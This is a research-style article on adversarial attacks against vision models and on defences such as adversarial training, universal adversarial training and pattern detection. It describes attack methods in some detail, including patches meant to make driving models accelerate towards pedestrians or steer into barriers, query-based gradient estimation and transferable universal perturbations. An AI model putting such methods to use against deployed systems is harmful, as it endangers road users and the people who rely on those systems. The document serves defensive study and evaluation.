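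In one scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h while someone is walking across. The attacker has put a patch on an advertising panel at a bus shelter, hoping to make the model recommend accelerating. The patch comes into view when it is about 30 metres, or 3.6 seconds, away, and it has to keep working as it grows and moves across the image.

Unlike the perturbations described so far, which add a little to every pixel, a patch replaces a small part of the image. Its area is limited, but its pixels can take any value. At the car's decision point, the patch took up 5% to 7% of the image's width. Drivers can easily see it, but a colourful panel at a bus shelter is not unusual.

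| Scenario | Success on the model used to make the patch | Success on the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 72% to 84% | 58% to 72% |
| Motorway, steering towards a barrier | 74% to 86% | 62% to 74% |

A single patch optimised for all three models succeeded 64% to 70% of the time. At the crossing, patches made for another model still had the intended effect on 65% to 79% of frames. Errors this persistent would be hard for a safety system to filter out as momentary glitches.

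These figures measure what the models recommended, not collisions, and Fernandez and colleagues ran only five trials for each combination. The researchers didn't print the patches. While optimising them, they shifted the patches by up to five pixels and varied the brightness by up to 10%, much less variation than weather and daylight produce. But physical attacks on simpler systems have worked outside simulators. Besides the eyeglass frames, NIST describes black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs.

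### Paying by the query

Without gradients, an attacker can estimate them from the model's outputs. Fernandez and colleagues did this with natural evolution strategies. For a patch θ and a loss L, the method picks N random directions zᵢ, takes a small step of size σ both ways along each, and compares the results:

estimated gradient = (1/2Nσ) · Σ [L(θ + σzᵢ) − L(θ − σzᵢ)] · zᵢ.

Each direction is weighted by how much it changes the loss. With 20 directions, each step takes 40 queries, and 150 steps take 6,000. Twenty directions are very few for a patch with 786,432 values, so each estimate is rough. The number of queries may be higher, because the researchers averaged the loss over five altered versions of every candidate patch. If each version needed its own query, the total was 30,000.

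To compute the loss this method needs, the attacker must get some kind of graded output from the model. NIST calls an attack "score-based" if it uses confidence scores and "decision-based" if it uses only the final label. In a decision-based attack, the attacker can't tell whether a small change has helped until the label changes, so many of these attacks start from an image the model already misclassifies and search along the decision boundary for one closer to the original.

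Either way, a single-image attacker has to repeat the work for every image. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per image, and one of the diffusion-based attacks in the cost comparison used 360. The next table shows how this adds up over 10,000 images.

| Attack | Queries in advance | Queries per image | Total for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-based, 1,000 per image | 0 | 1,000 | 10 million |
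| Query-based, 360 per image | 0 | 360 | 3.6 million |
| Patch found through queries | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Universal pattern from a substitute model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal pattern first, then 1,000 queries where it fails | 0 | 1, or 1,001 after a failure | About 4 million |

The last row assumes that the pattern works on 60% of images and that the attacker uses one query to check each image. Combining the two methods then saves about 60% of the queries. For 1,000-query attacks, the patch needs six images to save as many queries as it took to make, or 30 images if it actually took 30,000 queries.

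Query-based attacks are also slow. If the model's owner allows ten queries a second, 1,000 queries take 100 seconds, which is too long for live video even when the attack's total cost is acceptable.

### Moving a pattern to another model

An attack that makes no queries to the target relies on transfer. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses its gradients to compute a universal perturbation, and applies that perturbation to the target. FGSM perturbations can transfer too, but the attacker must compute a new gradient on the substitute for each image.

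The best-known results for universal patterns are now about ten years old. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one pattern for each of six ImageNet networks, with ε = 10, and tried it on the other five. Three of the six show the range:

| Pattern computed on | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% | 61.3% |
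| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% | 47.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% | 42.9% |

Even the lowest fooling rate, 39.2%, is about three times that of random noise on similar networks. The rate depends heavily on the choice of substitute. The VGG-19 pattern had a fooling rate of 53.6% on GoogLeNet, but the GoogLeNet pattern reached only 39.8% on VGG-19. The VGG-19 pattern had its highest rate on VGG-16, which has a similar architecture.

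In the radio experiments, patterns also transferred better between similar networks. Patterns made for one of two related kinds of recurrent network worked almost as well on the other, with success rates of 87% to 90%. Between recurrent and convolutional networks, success rates ranged from 49% to 87%.

Newer results come from models that match images with text. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, computed a universal image pattern with ε = 12 on one version of CLIP, a widely used model of this type. They also found a trigger word and substituted it for the most important word in each caption. The table gives success rates on six other models, when the task was to find the caption that belongs to an image:

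| Target model | Image pattern alone | One changed word alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 67% | 40% | 77% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 66% | 42% | 77% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 28% | 41% | 55% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 37% | 32% | 62% |
| ALBEF | 20% | 23% | 41% |
| TCL | 24% | 35% | 52% |

The image pattern was least effective on ALBEF and TCL, which are trained differently from CLIP. On both models, changing one word of the caption had more effect than changing every pixel of the image. The combined figures therefore overstate how well the image pattern transfers. Finding the most important word also takes some computation for each caption, so that part of the attack isn't fully universal. When Zhang, Bai and Huang replaced a random word instead, the combined rates fell to between 32% and 72%.

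These rates can't be compared directly with the older fooling rates because the tasks differ. They suggest that an attacker who knows the target's general model type is much more likely to succeed than one who has to guess it.

### Protecting photographs from AI editing

People may add a perturbation to protect themselves. Diffusion models can edit a photograph according to a written instruction, which makes it easy to fake a picture of a real person. Adding a perturbation before publishing the photograph can spoil such edits. The photograph's owner is then in the attacker's position, with the editing model as the target. The owner has the image but can't know which model or instruction someone will use.

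Most methods compute a separate perturbation for each photograph. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compute one pattern for all of them. They choose an unrelated subject, such as a tiger, and optimise the pattern so that the editing model's internal response to any photograph resembles its response to a picture of a tiger. A second loss term pushes the response away from the photograph's real content. The model then edits the picture as though it showed something else, and the result has little to do with the original.

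They trained the pattern on 10,000 images with captions, in 20 passes. That makes 200,000 image visits, against 100 steps per photograph for the separate methods, so the pattern pays for itself after roughly 2,000 photographs if a visit costs about as much as a step. Photo-sharing sites handle far more than that. The times below for a million photographs are multiples of the measured time for one:

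| Method | Graphics-card time per photograph | For a million photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbation, PhotoGuard encoder attack | 8 seconds | 93 days |
| Separate perturbation, Semantic Attack | 56 seconds | 1.8 years |
| Separate perturbation, PhotoGuard diffusion attack | 212 seconds | 6.7 years |
| FastProtect, which adapts prepared perturbations | 0.04 seconds | 11 hours |
| Universal pattern | Almost none | Almost none |

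Without a graphics card, the methods that attack each photograph separately took 5 to 45 minutes per photograph. Adding a universal pattern doesn't require a graphics card, so a phone could do it.

The universal pattern protected images about as well as separate perturbations did, even though it had a smaller budget (ε = 10 compared with 16). One measure of protection is the CLIP similarity between the edited picture and the original. On a set of real photographs, this similarity was 0.714 without protection, 0.661 with the universal pattern and between 0.652 and 0.678 with the separate methods. The pattern also worked on editing models that Lee and colleagues had not used to compute it.

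But someone who wants to edit the photograph can try to clean it first. In the main test, on generated images, the pattern lowered the similarity from 0.744 to 0.673. After JPEG compression it was 0.698, so about a third of the effect had gone. After a method that adds noise and then upscales the image it was 0.723, which removed about 70% of the effect. (A pattern that many people share is also easier to study and remove, a weakness that defenders against universal attacks can exploit.)

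The pattern can fail when the photograph resembles the chosen subject, as a bear resembles a tiger. It is also less reliable when someone replaces only part of a picture, especially if that part is very large or very small. Methods designed for that kind of editing do better.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A serious objection to much of this research is that criminals seem to manage without it. NIST summarises a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which are fake websites used to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

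Fraud against face recognition looks similar. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

None of these methods requires a gradient of the target model. The attackers also didn't need to keep every pixel within 10 units of an original, because a phishing page has to convince a victim who has no original to compare it with. On this view, a budget such as ε = 10 measures something few criminals care about, and the number of gradients an attack takes doesn't matter to someone who computes none.

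The phishing evidence is limited, however, because the 4,600 pages were only those the detector was unsure about. An optimised attack can make a model confidently wrong, as FGSM did with the maxout network on handwritten digits, and the researchers' sample would have excluded such pages. Their finding shows that attackers use simple tricks, but it can't show how rarely they use sophisticated ones.

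Researchers have also beaten commercial products with more technical methods. NIST mentions a universal attack on the security company Cylance's malware detector. Other researchers trained their own copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. NIST adds that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild, so they show that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone has a reason to prefer them to simpler methods such as wearing a wig.

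According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case and to evaluate defences. On this view, the attacks were never meant to represent the typical criminal. Those are good reasons to keep measuring them, but they are little help in deciding how much an ordinary company should spend on resisting them.

At least one real use requires changes that are hard to see. People who protect their photographs from AI editing want the pictures to look normal, and they rely on gradients that someone else may have computed.

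The objection is weaker for universal perturbations than for FGSM, because one skilled person can compute a universal pattern and publish it, and anyone who can add two images together can then use it.

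## What does the cost gap mean for defenders?

The standard defence against adversarial examples is to train on them, and a defender who does this runs far more attacks than most attackers will. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier for 100 passes over 49,000 images means attacking 4.9 million images, almost a hundred times the 50,000 at which a universal search and FGSM need the same amount of computation. Because the network changes as it trains, the time the defence takes depends on how quickly the defender can compute new perturbations or update old ones.

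### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image. With the symbols adapted, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, write the problem as

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y)].

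The maximum inside the brackets is the single-image attack. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so the defender uses a practical attack instead and repeats three steps for every batch:

1. Attack each image, using the network's current parameters.
2. Compute the loss on the perturbed images.
3. Change θ to lower that loss.

Ordinary training takes one gradient evaluation per image on each pass through the data. Training on examples from a k-step attack adds k more, so FGSM, which takes one step, doubles the computation, and seven-step PGD multiplies it by eight.

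In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on handwritten digits to lower the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

Training on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered the error rate on clean digits, from 1.14% to about 0.78% for networks of the same size. When the trained network misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

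However, this test used the same one-step attack as the training. Shafahi and colleagues later attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 8. Its accuracy was 91.4% on clean images, 95.2% under FGSM, and 0.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

### How catastrophic overfitting happens

A network trained on FGSM examples usually resists PGD for a while. It then suddenly loses that resistance but continues to resist FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

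To see the collapse in detail, Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and saved their parameters many times within each pass through the data. With ε = 8, the collapse came between passes 19 and 21 in all three runs. It followed this sequence:

1. At first the loss is close to linear around each image. FGSM and ten-step PGD find similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8 between them, and accuracy under PGD is about 45%.
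2. Over the next 200 to 300 batches the loss surface bends, and the cosine falls from 0.79 to 0.32. Someone who checks the network only once per pass, or every 383 batches, will probably miss this.
3. Accuracy under PGD then falls from 44% to 11% within 100 batches. Over the same batches, accuracy on clean images rises from 73% to 80%.
4. The FGSM perturbation now hardly raises the loss, so the network is in effect training on clean images. By the end of the pass, accuracy under PGD is 0.5%.

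The network ends up with gradient masking, which a weak test can miss completely. During the collapse, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD fooled the network on almost every image.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to add random noise before the gradient step to make the perturbed images less predictable, as Tramèr and colleagues did in their attack. This works at moderate budgets but not reliably at larger ones. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used random starts with ε = 16, and the network collapsed on the 13th pass. The best version saved during training had 26.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD. The final version had 0.0% under the same attack, though it still had 76.6% under FGSM and 80.8% on clean images.

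Another method, N-FGSM, draws the noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result to the budget. The training images are then more varied and often more heavily perturbed than anything an attacker is allowed to use.

Gradient alignment changes the network instead of the attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes it as maximising the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A high cosine means the loss is nearly linear in that neighbourhood, which FGSM needs to find a damaging perturbation. However, the extra gradient calculations use up most of the time that one-step training saves.

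### Why does the network collapse?

Researchers agree that the loss surface becomes distorted, but in 2026 they proposed different reasons for it.

Teymourian and colleagues blame the fixed step size. If every training perturbation has the same size, the network can lower its loss by classifying correctly at that distance from the image, without being correct at smaller distances. They call this epsilon overfitting. After a network trained with ε = 8 had collapsed, they tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high for a step of 6 but dropped sharply for a step of 2, although the smaller step changes the image less.

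Their remedy draws a random step size for each pixel value and lowers the maximum step size when the loss becomes less linear. It measures linearity from gradients that training already computes. In one run, the related warning signal began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a particular label. In their account, the FGSM perturbation carries information about the correct class, and the network learns to predict the label from the perturbation instead of the image. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described ten years earlier. Their account would explain why collapsed networks classify the FGSM versions of their training images at least as accurately as the clean versions.

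To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a training term based on the distance between each perturbation and the average perturbation for its class. With this term, the random-start method no longer collapsed, and its final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 34.0%. The evidence for a trigger is not entirely clear, though, because the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely in a collapsed network. Any class information in them must therefore be faint, and the researchers describe the trigger as weak.

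Pan asks why training doesn't undo the damage. He compared the collapsed parameters with a running average of the parameters from recent batches, which still had 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed parameters changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of that accuracy. Training follows the slope of the loss, and there is almost no slope along this line to move the parameters back toward the average.

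His remedy is to replace the parameters with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on a small validation set falls more than 8 points below its best value. He tested it on a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the remedy, none of the four runs collapsed, but Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The remedy is also sensitive to timing. In one run, raising the limit from 8 points to 10 delayed the first reset by one pass, and final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The remedy fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

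These accounts are partly compatible, since Pan describes how the parameters move and the other two describe what the network learns. Each paper reports a remedy that prevented the collapse in its own tests, so a successful remedy is not enough to decide between the accounts.

### Can one-step training match PGD?

Comparing training methods is difficult when each paper uses a different network, schedule and amount of data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and gave them all the same conditions. For CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 passes with ε = 8, allowed no extra data and averaged three runs. The table shows a selection:

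| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM with larger noise (N-FGSM) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| FGSM starting from universal perturbations | 80.6% | 49.4% | 2,552 s |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
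| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

The 37.3% for plain FGSM overstates how safe it is. For each network, Pan and Yao tested the saved version that had done best against PGD on validation images, so this figure probably comes from before the collapse. The random-start result is also less dependable than its average suggests, because its standard deviation across the three runs was 5.3 points.

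One training method keeps a small set of universal perturbations and starts each image's single gradient step from one of them. Because these perturbations already fool the classifier on many images, they make up for some of the steps that PGD would have taken. Training takes 36% as long as PGD with weight averaging, and accuracy under AutoAttack is about one percentage point lower.

A competing method stores an earlier perturbation for every training image and starts from that. It was slightly more robust, at 49.9%, but storing so many perturbations takes a lot of memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with larger images, it used 18.6 gigabytes, compared with 4.6 for the universal version. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.6%, and the universal version's was 18.9%.

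Another one-step method, LIET, removes label information during training. On Tiny-ImageNet it reached 19.9% in 11,463 seconds, while PGD with weight averaging reached 19.8% in 28,573 seconds. Pan helped invent both LIET and the universal starting point, so he had an interest in the outcome. However, the benchmark's code is public and its settings are the same for everyone.

Defenders therefore no longer need a slow method to keep their defence from collapsing. In his November 2026 paper, Pan reports that his one-step method reaches 50.45% on CIFAR-10, practically equal to PGD with weight averaging, and takes 1.05 hours instead of about two.

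### How robust are the best networks?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed its entries in July 2026. The best ImageNet network correctly classified 78.80% of clean images and 62.12% of images under attack with ε = 4. The best CIFAR-10 network scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack with ε = 8. The newest entries date from 2024, so later networks may have done better.

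Progress has still been fast. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record 38.61% on ImageNet at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 43.21% for a one-step network from 2020 and 70.69% for a network from 2023. Better ways of training against attacks account for only part of this progress. Pan and Yao point out that the leading entries use larger networks and, increasingly, hundreds of millions of artificial images, which explains much of the gap between the leaderboard's 75% and the 50% in their own benchmark.

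The choice of test still affects the result. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) tested several of the leaderboard's ImageNet networks on 1,000 images with ε = 4. One network's accuracy was 48.4% under 100-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

Defended networks are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared the ImageNet entries with undefended networks of the same design and found that the entries were 8.5 points less accurate on average. The most robust entry was 12.2 points less accurate than the best undefended network of any design. For a company that rarely faces attacks, those extra mistakes may matter more than the training time.

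All of these scores are for single-image attacks. Universal attacks on ImageNet commonly use ε = 10, two and a half times the leaderboard's budget.

### Training against one pattern

Training on a few universal perturbations can teach a network to resist those patterns, but an attacker can then compute a new one for the retrained network. A 2017 experiment tested this defense on VGG-F, an ImageNet network, using ten universal perturbations computed in advance. During five extra passes through the training data, each image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten patterns, scaled to the smallest size that would fool the network on that image. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining. A second round with ten new patterns gave 80.0%, and further rounds didn't improve on the first.

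A better defence would update the pattern as the network changes, but a complete search after every training step would take an enormous amount of computation. With 80,000 training steps and 50,000 gradient evaluations per search, it would need four billion. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this by keeping one perturbation throughout training and improving it a little each time. For every batch, their universal adversarial training does the following:

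1. Add the current δ to all the images in the batch.
2. Change θ to lower the average loss on these images.
3. Compute the average input gradient for the batch and add ε times its sign to δ.
4. Clip δ to the budget and keep it for the next batch.

The third step is a single FGSM step on the batch average. One is enough because the network changes only slightly between batches, so a pattern that worked on the last version is still a good starting point for the next. With 128 images per batch, the updates take about 10 million gradient evaluations over all of training, and training takes twice as long as usual.

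In the formula, the only change from ordinary adversarial training is that the maximum and the average trade places:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [the average of J(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)].

Shafahi and colleagues compared the result with other defences on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network and ε = 8 throughout:

| Trained on | Clean images | Universal attack | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
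| Clean images | 95.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| FGSM examples | 91.4% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD examples | 87.3% | 86.1% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| One evolving universal pattern | 93.5% | 91.8% | 37.3% | 17.2% |

Finding a universal perturbation for a trained network takes thousands of times as many gradients as finding an FGSM perturbation. But training against either one adds the same amount of computation, and training against seven-step PGD takes four times as long. Universal perturbations take the most computation to find but are among the attacks that need the least to train against, because the defender can spread the search for a single pattern over all of training, whereas PGD starts again for each image on each pass.

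A second version of the method takes about as long as ordinary training, rather than twice as long. It computes the gradients for the parameters and the pattern in a single backward pass, then updates the two together. Accuracy under the universal attack is 86.1%, the same as after PGD training.

Universal training can protect a system from people who reuse one pattern, but it offers little protection from someone who can compute gradients for each image. A network that resists every single-image perturbation up to a given size must also resist universal ones of that size, but the reverse doesn't hold. After universal training, accuracy under PGD was only 17.2%, and even that modest resistance seems to be a side effect of the update rule. Updating the pattern with Adam instead of the gradient's sign left accuracy under the universal attack almost the same, at 91.6%, but reduced accuracy under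 PGD to 2.6%.

The universally trained network can also help an attacker if its parameters become public. PGD examples computed on it reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 22.0%, while examples computed on the PGD-trained network left that accuracy at 77.4%. An attacker without access to the target could therefore improve their attack by using universal training on their own substitute model.

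For large perturbation budgets, universal training may still be the only practical choice. Shafahi and colleagues used it on ImageNet with ε = 10, a budget at which they knew of no network that could resist single-image attacks. A universal perturbation reduced the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet from 56.4% to 3.9%. After universal training, the network's accuracy was 49.5% on clean images and 42.0% under attack. The version with no extra training time reached only 28.3% under attack. On the larger ResNet-101, universal training raised accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 74.4%.

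### Finding and removing a repeated pattern

Reusing a pattern also gives the defender something to look for. In 2018, Akhtar, Liu and Mian published an early defence that puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove universal perturbations from incoming images. This second network is trained on perturbations computed for that classifier.

Such a filter works best against attackers who don't know about it. Shafahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which informed attackers easily defeated similar defences, at least with single-image attacks. An attacker who has the parameters of both networks can treat the filter and the classifier as one longer network and compute gradients through all of it. A universal search uses the same kind of gradients, so it could probably get past a filter too.

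Universal perturbations also leave traces inside the classifier. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, convert each layer's activity into shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Ten units with equal shares have an entropy of 2.30, while one unit with 91% and nine with 1% each have an entropy of about 0.50. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In the deep layers, entropy was clearly lower for the perturbed images, which suggests that a few features from the perturbation were dominating the prediction.

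Sun and colleagues use this finding to repair networks without computing any universal perturbations. They alter some clean images to lower the entropy inside the network, then train the network to classify those images correctly. The method needs at most 5% of the training data and took 19 minutes on average. Across seven networks, the average success rate of targeted universal attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, so the repaired networks still misclassified many attacked images, though rarely as the class the attacker wanted.

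An informed attacker could search for a pattern that fools the repaired network, or penalise low entropy during the search. This is why the 2017 experiment recomputed its perturbation after retraining. Testing only the old patterns would have made the defence look much stronger.

A defender who sees many images can also recover a repeated pattern by averaging. Suppose a service receives 900 images with the same pattern of +10s and −10s, and each pixel value normally varies with a standard deviation of 60 around an average that the defender knows. Averaging the images reduces the random variation to 60/√900 = 2, while the pattern still shifts each average by 10. The defender can then identify almost every sign in the pattern and subtract it from later images. If only one image in ten carries the pattern, the shift falls to 1, and recovering the signs as reliably takes 90,000 images. FGSM perturbations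 differ from image to image, so they mostly average out.

The attacker can switch to a new pattern before the defender has seen enough copies of the old one, for example by rerunning the original universal algorithm with the images in a different order. But every new pattern requires another search. If a search takes 50,000 gradient evaluations and the defender blocks each pattern after 900 images, the attacker uses about 56 evaluations per image, more than five times as many as a ten-step attack. Reusing patterns takes less computation than the ten-step attack only if each pattern works on more than 5,000 images. Good detection could therefore stop people who rely on a published pattern, while attackers who can compute gradients would do better to attack each image separately.
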